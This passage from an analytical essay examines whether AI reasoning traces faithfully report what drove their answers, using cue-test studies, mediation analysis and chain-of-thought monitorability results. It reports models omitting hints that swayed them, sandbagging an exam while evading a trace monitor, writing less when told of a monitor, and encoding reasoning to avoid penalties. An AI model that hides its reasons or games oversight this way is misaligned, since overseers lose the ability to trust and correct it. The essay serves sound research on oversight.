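Fallis (2003), in *Intentional gaps in mathematical proofs*, distinguishes steps that an author has worked out but omitted from the paper from steps that the author has never worked out but is confident could be. These gaps look the same on the page. Andersen (2020), in *Acceptable gaps in mathematical proofs*, interviewed mathematicians about how they review papers and found that their practices limit the number of certain kinds of deliberate gap.

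A project from October 2026 offers some evidence about how often accepted gaps hide mistakes. The classification of finite simple groups lists all the building blocks of finite groups, the mathematical objects that describe symmetry. About 100 mathematicians proved it over several decades, in roughly 15,000 pages. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom, 2026) reports that staff at Axiom Math directed dozens of AI agents that rewrote the whole proof in Lean in 24 days.

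The result has 43.1 million lines, or nearly 2,900 for each page of the original. Formal proofs are usually several times longer than written ones, but this one is far longer than that, probably partly because the agents also had to formalise earlier mathematics that the original authors could take for granted.

The work exposed errors in the published arguments. Most were minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and missing conditions in the statement of a result. But Axiom also lists 34 "noteworthy deviations" from the published record, about one for every 440 pages. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which mathematicians use to show that nothing is missing from the list. Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem's 1986 proof depended on a claim to which Axiom found counterexamples. The theorem is still true, and Axiom gave it a new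 proof. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues otherwise followed the original approach in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

The classification itself survived, which is fairly encouraging for authors who skip steps. But the figure of 34 doesn't tell us how many gaps were harmful, because it also counts misprints and false claims, which are mistakes in what an author did write. The missing conditions are more relevant, because the argument needed something that the text left out. The classification is also one of the most famous proofs in mathematics, and proofs with fewer readers may be worse.

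The project may also have missed some mistakes. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, warn that an AI system can change an argument while translating it into Lean, so that Lean accepts a proof that differs from the written one. They show that this happened with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. If the system has translated the theorem's statement correctly, a proof that Lean accepts does prove the theorem, but the written steps may still be wrong. Similarly, we learn nothing about the gaps in a model's trace when a proof checker confirms its answer.

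Traces probably deserve less trust than published proofs. Mathematicians know that a referee or a colleague may ask them to fill a gap, and they usually can. We can ask a model to fill a gap too, but it may supply a step it never used, as Claude did when it described carrying the one.

### Three reasons for silence

When a fact is missing from a trace, there are three likely reasons: the reader already knows it, the model didn't use it, or the model used it but left it out. The meaning of "conduct" is missing because readers know it. The theory of electrons in metals is probably missing because the model didn't use it. The professor's remark is missing even though the model used it. The user already knows about the remark, which makes it "stale news" in Lewis's phrase, but doesn't know that it affected the answer.

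The fact that silver conducts better is harder to classify. Without the professor's remark, the model gives silver a probability of 0.88, so it presumably has some information in silver's favour. With the remark, the probability is 0.28. The model may have compared the two metals and let the professor's opinion outweigh the result, or it may never have compared them.

We could test this by adding a sentence to the prompt with the professor's remark: "For this question, assume that silver and steel conduct heat equally well." Silver's probability should then fall well below 0.28 if the model was already using silver's advantage, and stay about the same if it wasn't.

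The new sentence could itself introduce conductivity into the model's reasoning. We therefore need a control that mentions conductivity but leaves silver's advantage in place, such as "Silver and steel both conduct heat". If the control alone raised silver to 0.60, say, the model probably wasn't comparing the metals' conductivities until the prompt mentioned them.

Either result would count against the trace. If the model compared the metals and overrode the comparison, the trace should include the objection and the reason for setting it aside. If the model had the information but never compared the metals, the trace should make that clear, because the user asked for a comparison and readers will assume that the model made one.

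To separate all three reasons, we need to test the readers as well as the model:

| Reason for silence | If we change the fact and run the model again | If we ask readers what the trace left out |
|---|---|---|
| The reader knows it | The answer may change | They supply the fact and see how it was relevant |
| The model didn't use it | The answer stays the same | Their replies don't matter |
| The model used it and didn't say so | The answer changes | They don't supply it, or don't realise that it mattered |

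Both tests can go wrong. The answer may stay the same because the model had a backup, as with the two cannonballs. And readers who know about the test may look harder for omissions than usual.

We could also ask the model to write for a ten-year-old. If the new trace explains what "conduct" means but still doesn't mention the professor, it is less likely that the model left the professor out because it was relying on what readers know. This is weaker evidence, because the new instruction may also change how the model reaches its answer.

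Leaving out a fact that the model used is less likely to mislead if the model discloses the omission. Grice's maxims assume a cooperative speaker, which a model may not be, but he also describes several ways in which people fail to follow them. A speaker may break a maxim quietly, which is likely to mislead, or openly opt out, for example by saying "I cannot say more; my lips are sealed." A model with confidential instructions could opt out by writing "Part of my prompt is confidential, and it affected this answer". The reader would not learn the instructions, but would know that the trace was incomplete.

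Grice also describes clashes between maxims. A speaker should be informative but shouldn't say things without adequate evidence, and sometimes can't do both. A model might be in this position if its answer depended on the professor's remark but the network had no record of that dependence. Leaving the dependence out of the trace would then be a limitation rather than concealment.

To test whether a model is unable to report the influence of a professor's opinion, we could show it the question in a separate run and ask it to predict how the opinion would change its answer. If its predictions are poor, it may well be unable to report the influence. Good predictions might mean that the model can detect the influence and leaves it out, or only that it has learned from its training data that language models tend to agree with experts. We could check by comparing its predictions about itself with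 its predictions about other models. If it is no better at predicting its own behaviour, it is probably relying on general knowledge.

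## Is a trace unfaithful or only incomplete when it omits a cue that changed the answer?

The spoon case imitates a common experiment, the cue test. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a cue that favours a different option. If the model switches to that option, they check whether its trace mentions the cue. If it doesn't, many call the trace unfaithful. Others reply that the trace may only be incomplete, and have run further tests on such traces to support this.

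### The cue test and its results

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023. In one version, they rearranged the options in a prompt so that the correct one was always in the same place, such as (B). Barez and colleagues recount that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose the option in that place even when it was wrong, and justified the choice in their traces without mentioning the order of the options. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks.

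In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues tested six kinds of cue on two newer models trained to reason at length. When a cue changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used the same six kinds of cue on 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights. (The three classifiers that disagreed about faithfulness were judging traces from these runs.) By the strictest classifier's count, the share of traces that acknowledged the cue ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The size of the model made little difference, but the kind of cue made a lot:

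| What the cue tells the model | Traces that acknowledge it |
|---|---|
| It chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor favours this option | 53.9% |
| Tags in the prompt list this option as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

The sixth cue, the order of the options, changed too few answers for a useful comparison.

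In Young's study, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of the cues, nearly twice the rate that Chen and colleagues found. Young suggests that the cues were more explicit than Chen's, that the judge used a looser standard for acknowledgement, and that the model itself may have changed. So we can't treat this rate as a fixed property of a model.

Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, reports a much lower rate, with eleven leading models from late 2025 mentioning the cue in only 20.7% of runs. But this figure includes runs where the cue had no effect on the answer, so many of the omissions may have been harmless. When Mehta asked the models afterward whether they had noticed any hints, they said yes 99.4% of the time. Mehta concludes that they had seen the cues and chosen not to report them, but this doesn't follow, because the cue was still in the conversation and a model could have found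 it by looking again.

People who see only the final answer learn even less. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young searched for words such as "professor" in 10,506 cases where a model had followed a cue. In 55.4% of these cases, such words appeared in the trace but not in the answer, and in 11.8% they appeared in neither. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B used such words in 93% of its traces and in none of its 819 answers.

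### The case for calling these traces unfaithful

Barez and colleagues set four requirements for a faithful trace:

- **Causal relevance.** Each step must matter to the answer. If we could replace a step with its opposite and get the same answer, the step is irrelevant.
- **Causal dependence.** The answer must depend on the reasoning, and not on an ulterior motive. In their example, someone adds the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm" to the question about the triangle. The model copies 32 into its last step and never mentions the line.
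- **Completeness.** The trace must disclose every critical cause of the conclusion.
- **Soundness.** The reasoning must meet the proper standards for its subject, such as logic or law.

They describe all four as jointly necessary, but they also write that soundness is not strictly required, since a model may really have reasoned badly. They summarize a faithful explanation as one that "identifies all causally important factors" and correctly describes how they relate to one another.

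The spoon trace fails this standard even if every sentence in it is true and helped to produce the answer. Barez and colleagues don't require a trace to put every internal computation into words, but they do require it to include critical causes. The line about the professor is a critical cause on any reading of the term because it reversed the answer, and the model could have mentioned it in a few words.

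They also classify failures by how much a reader can still learn from the trace. They call Claude's account of carrying the one in 36 + 59 "lossy, not false", but they call traces that omit a cue "actively misleading" because such traces present a different process from the one that produced the answer.

In one case there is good evidence that the reasoning in a trace played no part in producing the answer. Anthropic researchers gave a model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. The trace contained a derivation that ended in 4, but an analysis of the model's internals showed that it had worked backwards, choosing an intermediate value of 0.8 because that would lead to 4. A cue test alone shows that the cue changed the answer and that the trace omits it, but not whether the reasoning in the trace also contributed to the answer.

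### The case for calling them incomplete

Zaman and Srivastava think the cue test mistakes incompleteness for unfaithfulness. They ran it on three small models, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-3-4B, with questions from three sets: ARC-Easy and OpenbookQA, which cover science, and StrategyQA, which has yes-or-no questions that take several steps. They used three cues:

- The professor cue was a line stating that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option.
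- The metadata cue gave the option in XML, a format for labelling data.
- The black squares cue marked the option with black squares. The prompt also included four worked examples with squares beside the correct answers.

In each case, they chose the option at random from those the model had not picked on its own.

About 80% or more of the traces that followed a cue failed to acknowledge it, whatever the model, question set or cue. The exceptions were two larger models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-3-32B, on OpenbookQA, where the lowest figure was 65%. For the metadata and black squares cues, nearly all the traces that followed the cue failed to acknowledge it.

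Zaman and Srivastava then gave the flagged traces two other tests. In the filler test, they replaced the whole trace with three dots. If the answer changed, the trace had been doing some work, so it passed. In the unlearning test, they altered the model's weights to make it unlearn one step at a time, and then asked for an answer without a trace. A trace passed if unlearning any of its steps changed the answer. This test works only if the model gives the same answer with and without a trace. Here are the results for the professor cue, added up over the three sets of questions:

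| | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that switched to the professor's | 1,821 | 287 | 676 |
| Flagged by the cue test | 1,497 (82%) | 280 (98%) | 643 (95%) |
| Flagged traces that passed the filler test | 565 of 1,497 (38%) | 89 of 280 (32%) | 53 of 118 (45%) |
| Flagged traces that passed the unlearning test | 264 of 985 (27%) | 133 of 173 (77%) | 49 of 58 (84%) |

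The totals combine very different results. Gemma's flagged traces passed the filler test 45% of the time on ARC-Easy but never on StrategyQA. The unlearning test is also lenient, since a single step is enough to pass. Most of the flagged traces from Llama-3-8B were unusable, largely because many were empty, and an empty trace is incomplete but can hardly misstate anything.

These results show that a trace can omit the cue and still affect the answer. Both tests measure only whether the reasoning matters to the answer, so they don't show that the traces are good reports. A trace that fails the tests may still describe the model's internal computation correctly.

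### Does one mention in sixteen traces excuse the other fifteen?

Zaman and Srivastava also sampled 128 traces for each question. If n of these followed the cue and c of the n mentioned it, the chance that k of them, picked at random, include at least one mention is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. They averaged this over the questions. For Gemma with the professor cue, the result was close to 0.9 at k = 16. For the two small Llama models it rose more slowly and stayed below 0.5. With the other two cues, it hardly rose at all for any of the small models, though for Qwen-3-32B it rose somewhat with all three.

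They argue that if a model omits a cue only because a trace has to be selective, further traces will sometimes include it, whereas if the traces are unfaithful, further ones will also omit it. They therefore take the rise as a sign of incompleteness.

However, the chance of at least one mention rises with k whenever single traces ever mention the cue. Suppose the spoon model mentions the professor in 13% of the traces that lead to steel, independently each time. The chance of at least one mention in 16 traces is then

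1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89.

A supervisor who reads one trace has only a 13% chance of finding a mention of the professor, whatever the reason the other 87% omit it. The model might be compressing its reasoning, or it might be trying to hide the professor's influence and failing about one time in eight.

Zaman and Srivastava anticipate the objection that they are selecting lucky runs, and reply that if mentions were due to luck, the curves for all three cues would have similar shapes and differ at most in their base rates. But different base rates are enough to produce the curves they found. In their first experiment, about 18% of the Gemma traces that followed the professor cue mentioned it, compared with about 0.5% for the metadata cue. If those rates applied to every trace, the chance of at least one mention in 16 traces would be 96% for the professor and 8% for the metadata, so one curve would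 rise steeply and the other would look almost flat.

The difference between cues still suggests that the model can report a professor's influence but seldom or never reports the influence of XML tags. Zaman and Srivastava suspect that models treat a person's recommendation as something worth acknowledging. If so, omissions of the professor are easier to fix, since the model already mentions the professor some of the time, though this doesn't make any particular trace more accurate.

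They attribute much of the apparent unfaithfulness to tight token limits, but the experiment gave the models more attempts without raising the limit on each one. The evidence on length is mixed. Barez and colleagues cite a study in which DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to reason at length, mentioned cues 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3. But Young found no consistent relationship between the length of a model's traces and how often they acknowledged the cue, and Chen and colleagues found that traces that omitted the cue tended to be longer. The spoon trace is very short, so the model had room to add "and a professor agrees".

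The AI model that judged whether each trace acknowledged the cue, gpt-oss-20b, was also error-prone. It agreed with Zaman and Srivastava's own labels on 80 of 100 traces, with a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%. These figures imply that the two researchers found 16 acknowledgements, and that the judge caught five of these, missed 11 and reported nine that weren't there. The misses and false reports nearly cancel out in the overall share of flagged traces, so that share may be about right, but they don't cancel out when we check whether at least one of many traces mentions the cue. A judge that wrongly reports a mention in nine of every 84 traces without one would, on average, report at least one in 16 such traces 84% of the time. This error rate can't apply to every cue, since the judge hardly ever reported a mention of the metadata, but it makes the steep curve for the professor harder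 to trust.

Zaman and Srivastava were more worried about mentions of the cue that the judge had missed. They repeated the filler and unlearning tests using only traces that contained none of the cue's words, and got much the same results. This addresses the concern for those two tests, but not for the sampling experiment.

### Direct and indirect effects

Their best evidence comes from causal mediation analysis, which divides the effect of a cue into a part that goes through the trace and a part that doesn't. Let p(prompt, trace) be the probability of the option the cue favours. The direct effect is the change when we add the cue but keep the trace the model wrote without it:

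direct effect = p(with cue, original trace) − p(without cue, original trace).

The indirect effect is the change when we leave the cue out but paste in the trace that the cue induced:

indirect effect = p(without cue, induced trace) − p(without cue, original trace).

With the four probabilities we gave for the professor's remark and the reasoning it induces, the direct effect in the spoon case is 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20. The indirect effect is 0.55 − 0.10 = 0.45. The total effect of the remark is 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60, which is less than 0.65, the sum of the direct and indirect effects.

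The random draw helps explain why they don't add up. Suppose again that one number between 0 and 1 settles the answer, and that steel gets the range from 0 up to its probability. The steel answers then fall into four groups:

| Draw | What it takes to get steel | Share of steel answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.10 | Neither the remark nor the induced reasoning | 14% |
| 0.10 to 0.30 | Either one is enough | 29% |
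| 0.30 to 0.55 | The induced reasoning is enough, but the remark alone is not | 36% |
| 0.55 to 0.70 | Both | 21% |

The direct effect covers draws from 0.10 to 0.30, and the indirect effect covers draws from 0.10 to 0.55. Adding them counts the range from 0.10 to 0.30 twice, which adds 0.20 too much, and omits the range from 0.55 to 0.70, which leaves out 0.15. The sum is therefore 0.05 too high.

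Zaman and Srivastava measured both effects using traces that never mentioned the cue. With the professor cue, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions. It was larger than the direct effect for Llama-3-8B on two sets and smaller for Gemma on two. The direct effect was generally larger with the metadata cue, which gives the answer away, and the indirect effect was generally larger with the black squares. Qwen-3-32B was an exception, because the traces it wrote under the metadata cue made the suggested option less likely.

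One of their examples shows how a cue can affect an answer through the trace. The question asked what kind of environment an Arizona desert containing fossilised wood used to be. Without a cue, Gemma went through all four options and chose desert. When the cue was that a professor favoured forest, Gemma listed the same facts about wood, deserts and forests, left out glaciers and grasslands, and chose forest. The trace never mentions the professor, and it gives a good argument for forest, which is the right answer.

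An indirect effect shows that the trace helped produce the answer, but not that a reader can learn from the trace why the model gave that answer. Suppose a drug company treats a doctor to a holiday. The doctor then reads the trials of its drug more kindly, writes down the favourable results and prescribes the drug because of them. The notes contributed to the prescription, but a patient who reads them won't learn about the holiday.

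Some researchers would call a trace faithful even if it omits a cue that changed the answer, as long as the cue acted only through the trace's text. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* treats a trace as unfaithful when information reaches the answer without passing through the trace. Oddly, this means that the more thoroughly a cue biases the text, the less it counts against the trace's faithfulness.

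### Nudged reasoning

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, looked more closely at how a cue biases the text. They used 40 questions on which DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B was at least ten percentage points more likely to choose a wrong answer when told that a professor favored it. For each question, they took one trace that reached the professor's answer without mentioning the professor. They pasted the trace's first sentence under the question, with the cue removed, and let the model finish 100 times. Then they did the same with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on.

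The more of the trace they pasted in, the more often the model gave the professor's answer. The rate usually climbed gradually, with no single sentence causing most of the rise. The cue also made the model less likely to reconsider, as the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the cue was in the prompt.

They call this "nudged reasoning". At each step, a model chooses which fact to recall, how to present it and whether to go back, and the cue slightly biases each choice. They think the result is usually better described as genuine but biased reasoning than as an excuse the model makes up after settling on its answer. Such cues fail to change the answer more than 80% of the time, which supports this view, because a model that simply adopted the professor's answer would switch more often. But they chose questions where the cue worked and one trace for each, so the experiment doesn't show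 how common nudging is among all traces that omit a cue.

Nudging can be harder for supervisors to detect than made-up reasons, which might include a false sentence. Every sentence in a nudged trace may be true, and every step may look normal, because the bias lies in what the model selected.

Macar and colleagues found a similar pattern with no planted cue. They asked Qwen3-8B whether to interview candidates for an IT job and changed only the name on the CV, for example to suggest a Black woman or a white man. The traces almost never mentioned race or sex as a reason. But the name affected how often the model wrote certain kinds of sentence, such as one calling a candidate overqualified, and these sentences affected the decision. On average, differences in the kinds of sentence used accounted for 77.5% of the name's effect. By the mediation test, the traces influenced the decision, but an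 employer who read them could not tell that the name had mattered.

### Does influence create a duty to mention?

Calling these omissions a fault assumes that a trace should include everything that influenced the answer. According to the forum post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, we don't ask this of people. Any difficult decision depends on a huge number of factors. The person making it is unaware of some and would need far too many words to list the rest, so we accept that an explanation will leave some out.

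The post also objects to treating an answer that depends on the trace alone as the ideal. An accurate trace may have had no influence on the answer, as we have seen. Conversely, the answer could depend entirely on a trace that carried a hidden message, with the visible argument just for show. (The author first described the 2023 experiment as showing that answers varied while traces stayed roughly constant, but later withdrew this. In fact, the models wrote new justifications for their new answers.)

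A related argument is that a model can omit a cue without trying to hide it, because training rewards traces for leading to good answers and mentioning a cue often doesn't help. A model that accepts a professor's opinion can go straight to the argument for it, while a model that distrusts the opinion has something to discuss. This may explain a result that Young cites from Elijah Cornish and Anna Rogers. On 445 logic puzzles, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time.

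These arguments show that a trace need not mention something merely because it influenced the answer, as the question mark in the prompt did. They also count against calling every omission deception. But they don't excuse the spoon trace for omitting the professor's line, because that line reversed the answer, could have been mentioned in one short sentence, and is a poor reason to choose a spoon. Nobody expects judges to list everything that influenced them, but we wouldn't excuse a judge who gave legal reasons for a ruling and left out a minister's phone call that had changed it.

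Barez and colleagues give three reasons for holding models to a higher standard than people. First, in important matters we can check what people tell us against documents and other evidence, but people often rely on traces without checking them this way. Second, training can teach a model, deliberately or by accident, to pursue an aim without writing about it. Third, we can legitimately inspect a model's activations, which we can't do with a person's thoughts.

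Requiring models to report every cue would have drawbacks, though. Mehta told the models to look for cues before answering and to state any they found. They mentioned the cue every time there was one, but they also reported cues in 68.2% of prompts that had none. Their accuracy fell by 15.9 percentage points, and they followed the cues more often. A trace that attributes the answer to a nonexistent cue is no improvement on one that omits a real cue, so it would be better to require models to report only influences that made a difference to the answer.

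### How theories of contrast and relevance judge the omission

The cue test is already contrastive. It keeps only the cases in which the model gave one answer with the cue and another without it. If the foil is the answer to the bare question, as we proposed for supervision, the cue is the difference between fact and foil because of how the researchers selected the cases. Every trace that the test correctly flags is therefore incomplete for that foil. The filler test, the unlearning test and mediation analysis can't overturn this, because they concern what the trace did, not what it left out. (If the program draws tokens at random, a few switches may happen by chance.)

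The same trace may be complete for a different foil, such as wood. Zaman and Srivastava are right that the trace can accurately report part of the reasoning. Their view is mistaken only if "incomplete" suggests that the missing part is minor.

All three tests of relevance give the same verdict, because the professor's line was relevant on each of them. A trace could leave the line out only under the rule we rejected, which lets a trace omit any cause that a later one screens off. That rule would also excuse the doctor's notes.

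Whether the trace is also unfaithful depends on what it includes. It is unfaithful, for example, if it presents reasons as the source of the answer when they had no part in producing it. In 57% of the steel answers in the table of draws, the model would not have answered steel without the induced reasoning, so a trace that presents this reasoning as leading to steel is accurate but incomplete. In another 29%, either the reasoning or the remark would have been enough. As with the two cannonballs, we can't conclude that the reasoning played no part just because the remark would have been enough without it. In the remaining 14%, the model would have answered steel without either, and we can't tell from these figures whether its stated reasons played any part.

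A missing cue shows that a trace omits something important, but it is not enough to show that the trace is unfaithful. The omission may be harder to catch than unfaithfulness. A supervisor can detect reasons that don't affect the answer by editing the trace and seeing that the answer stays the same. But if the cue shaped the reasons, editing them will change the answer, and the trace will look sound until someone also changes the prompt.

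## Does the required completeness depend on who reads the trace and why?

A supervisor who worries about deference cares a great deal about the professor's influence, while someone who just wants a spoon that heats up quickly may care more about silver. So perhaps a trace can be complete or incomplete only for a particular reader with a particular purpose.

### Explaining something to someone

In *Explanatory pragmatism*, Nyrup and Robinson (2022) treat an explanation as an act of communication that is good to the extent that it helps an audience understand something. They define understanding as being able to draw the inferences that some purpose requires. Someone may understand a fridge well enough to keep food fresh in it but not well enough to repair it.

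By their definition, a system is explainable by an explainer to an audience, in a given context, to the extent that the explainer can give the audience the information it needs to draw those inferences. Without a specified audience and purpose, the question of how explainable the system is has no definite answer.

Nyrup and Robinson's main example is an AI system that uses brain scans to predict whether patients will recover consciousness after a brain injury. It is a simple formula with nine inputs, and its predictions were correct for 88% of the patients in an independent test. Nyrup and Robinson think it is highly explainable to a neuroscientist who wants to compare it with other studies. But a doctor deciding whether to use it on a different population needs to know why the patterns of brain activity it relies on are associated with recovery, and nobody knows enough to explain this.

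An explanation's purpose can be one the audience doesn't care about. Van Fraassen's relevance relation reflects what the person asking wants, but Nyrup and Robinson start from what people discussing the explanation think the audience should be able to do. So a user who would be happy with any confident answer may still need to hear about silver.

### Three readers of the spoon trace

For a user deciding whether to believe "steel", the most important omission is that silver conducts heat better, because that makes the answer wrong. But the professor's remark matters too, even if the user typed it, because the user may take the model's answer for a second opinion when it is mostly the professor's opinion again. Nyrup and Robinson imagine a similar case, in which a doctor has a blood test and an AI system's prediction that both suggest a patient will recover. If the blood test measures a by-product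 of the same brain activity that the system relies on, it adds little to the prediction.

Suppose that when nobody offers an opinion, the model picks the right option 88% of the time and each of the three wrong ones 4% of the time. An answer of "steel" then multiplies the odds that steel is right by 0.88 ÷ 0.04 = 22. Now suppose a professor has backed steel, and the model answers "steel" 98% of the time when steel is right and 70% of the time when it is wrong. The same answer now multiplies the odds by only 0.98 ÷ 0.70 = 1.4. A user who doesn't know that the model defers to professors will give its answer far too much weight.

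A grader who marks each step has a different job, which is to determine whether the step is true and whether it follows from the ones before. Developers use such marks in training because a model learns more from labels on steps than from labels on answers alone, as *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) notes. For this grader, the missing comparison with silver is a serious gap, but the professor hardly matters, because "Steel is a metal" is true whatever led the model to write it. The grader also has to check traces that end in the right answer. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* found that correct answers to school mathematics problems often came with invalid traces, especially on harder problems, even though the experiment gave the models no reason to hide anything.

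A safety monitor, which may be a person or another AI system, checks whether the model is acting on reasons it shouldn't. For this reader, the trace's main omission is the professor's remark. The monitor also needs a rough outline of the model's internal operations, with enough detail to distinguish deference to experts from a preference for repeated options.

| Missing item | User | Grader | Safety monitor |
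|---|---|---|---|
| The professor's remark | Matters: the answer is not a second opinion | Hardly matters | Matters most |
| Silver conducts heat better | Matters most | Matters most | Matters if the model knew and overrode it |
| The meaning of "conduct" | Only if the user doesn't know it | Doesn't | Doesn't |
| The rule of inference | Doesn't | Only if the step is in doubt | Doesn't |
| The internal operations | Don't | Don't | Matter in outline |
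| The random draw | Matters a little: another try might give another answer | Doesn't | Matters less than the pattern over many runs |
| The training data | Don't | Don't | Matter only to someone who wants to fix the model |
| The electricity supply | Doesn't | Doesn't | Doesn't |

The three columns differ less than we might expect. If the model had written "Silver conducts heat better than steel, but I am going along with the professor", and this was true, that sentence would have given all three readers most of what they need.

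### What if the speaker isn't cooperative?

The main objection to allowing omissions based on context is that doing so assumes a cooperative speaker. If speakers follow Grice's maxim and say as much as the purpose requires, we can assume they left out nothing important. Nyrup and Robinson acknowledge that people also use explanations to mislead, but they call such uses "parasitic" on the normal one, as lying is on honest assertion. That may be true of human conversation, but whether it is true of reasoning traces depends on how developers train the model.

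In one of Nyrup and Robinson's examples, an AI system predicts that a patient will not come out of a coma, and the patient's relatives, who believe in astrology, ask why. If the only purpose were to help the relatives tell a coherent story about the illness, an astrological account would count as a good explanation. Nyrup and Robinson accept this, but reply that accuracy is nearly always one of the purposes too, and that leaving it out would be paternalistic and perhaps manipulative.

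This is a good reply about what designers should aim for, but training rewards whatever the developers measure. If users rate the traces, reassuring ones will score well. If a grader marks the steps, the spoon model's trace will score higher if it omits the professor, because "a professor thinks so" would lose marks as a step in an argument about physics.

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* summarises several experiments that suggest training can have this effect. When researchers penalised bad reasoning in traces, models kept exploiting flaws in their tasks but wrote harmless-looking traces. When researchers penalised particular strings of text, models began to encode their reasoning. In a 2026 experiment, models learned to leave their misbehaviour out of the trace after training only on documents that described a monitor.

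*The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* also predicts that traces will mislead when training pushes against revealing the real reasoning, but it argues that models still have a reason to write out their thinking on hard problems, because plain language is a very good way for them to think. In a test of this limit reported in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), researchers gave the model a programming task and asked it to secretly solve a difficult mathematics problem at the same time. It solved some of the problems, but a monitor that could see its reasoning and actions always noticed. This protection doesn't extend to a question about spoons, which the model can answer without writing anything down.

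So the reader's needs can determine what a trace should include, but we shouldn't assume that the trace meets them. Whoever sets the standard also has to check for omissions without relying on the model to disclose them.

### Does an omission cost a monitor more than padding?

A monitor can skip superfluous sentences in a trace but can't read what the trace leaves out. *Monitoring monitorability*, a paper by OpenAI researchers, uses a score that shows how much this matters. The score multiplies the share of problem cases that a monitor catches by the share of harmless cases that it lets through.

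Suppose we want to know whether a professor's opinion influenced an answer, and the model's traces look the same whether it did or not. The monitor then flags both kinds of trace at the same rate, f, and its score is

f × (1 − f),

which is never more than 0.25, the score for guessing at random. Now suppose the model does report the influence, but in the middle of several pages of padding. A monitor that catches 80% of the affected traces and correctly passes 90% of the others scores 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72. With the same 90%, padding would have to make the monitor miss about 72% of the reports before it did as much damage as leaving them out.

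The usual reply is that longer traces make the important parts harder to find. A person with hundreds of traces to read might well miss 72% of such sentences, and Lewis considered an explanation bad if it was too long to take in. Extra detail also causes false alarms. On one set of programming tasks, OpenAI found that its monitor flagged harmless traces from an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, because they mentioned improper shortcuts that the model had tried and then undone.

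For AI monitors, though, the evidence mostly favors longer traces. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that problems become easier to detect as models reason for longer, and that monitors do far worse if they see only actions and final outputs. This doesn't quite answer the reply, because the longer traces presumably contained more reasoning, not just more words. But AISI found that length also makes it harder for a model to control what its trace contains.

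Monitors also differ from each other. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* cites an evaluation in which readers used traces to predict whether answers were correct. How much the traces helped depended heavily on how capable the reader was and whether it could see the prompt. A monitor that can see the spoon prompt will at least notice the professor and may suspect something, while one that has only the trace has no reason to.

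### What current monitors miss

OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor through its traces than GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the difference comes from shorter traces that omit or weaken the evidence a monitor needs, some of which are almost empty. In three of the tests, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer traces of equal length.

In two others it did not close, and one of these closely resembles the spoon case. It paired health questions with a patient's opinion, which shifted Astra's answers, but the traces gave what looked like an independent rationale. Astra's final answers in this test acknowledged the influence more often than Sol's did. By contrast, the models that Young tested often mentioned a cue in the trace but not in the answer. A user who sees only the answer and a monitor that sees only the trace can therefore miss different things.

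Astra also wrote less when told about a monitor. OpenAI told it to attack a decoy computer system, and a monitor that read only its traces caught every successful attack. Then OpenAI added a message that such a monitor was watching, without asking Astra to hide anything. The monitor caught substantially fewer attacks, and some attacks at the highest reasoning settings had no trace. A monitor that also had access to Astra's actions still caught every attack.

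A model's actions help a monitor less when the behaviour looks innocent. In another test, OpenAI told Astra to do badly on purpose in a multiple-choice exam about dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its traces caught less than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The first stage of OpenAI's regular monitoring system, which saw the whole record except the instruction to do badly, caught almost none from either model. A deliberate wrong answer looks just like an honest one, and so does "steel". A monitor most needs a complete trace in these cases.

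In most of these tests, OpenAI told Astra to misbehave, so they show what it can do more than what it tends to do. They also don't show how other developers' models compare. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) list five conditions for monitoring to work: the model must need its trace for complex reasoning, the trace must be readable, it must be faithful, the monitor must catch harmful behaviour, and the trace must help the monitor do so. They found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each report on some of these conditions, but none on all five.

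The last condition is easy to overlook. A monitor may do well but no better than a rule that looks only at the final answer, in which case it gains nothing from the trace. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) gives this as a reason not to treat successful monitoring as proof that traces are faithful. Davies and Bearman suggest that developers measure what a trace contributes by comparing monitors that can read it with monitors that see only actions.

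### Could follow-up questions fill the gaps?

Railton thought scientists wanted to be able to supply any part of the ideal explanatory text on demand, rather than write it all out. If a model could do that for its own answers, perhaps a short trace would be enough. All three readers could start with the same 16 words and then ask for what they need. The user might ask how silver compares, the grader why the cookware is relevant, and the monitor whether the model would have answered "steel" without the professor's remark.

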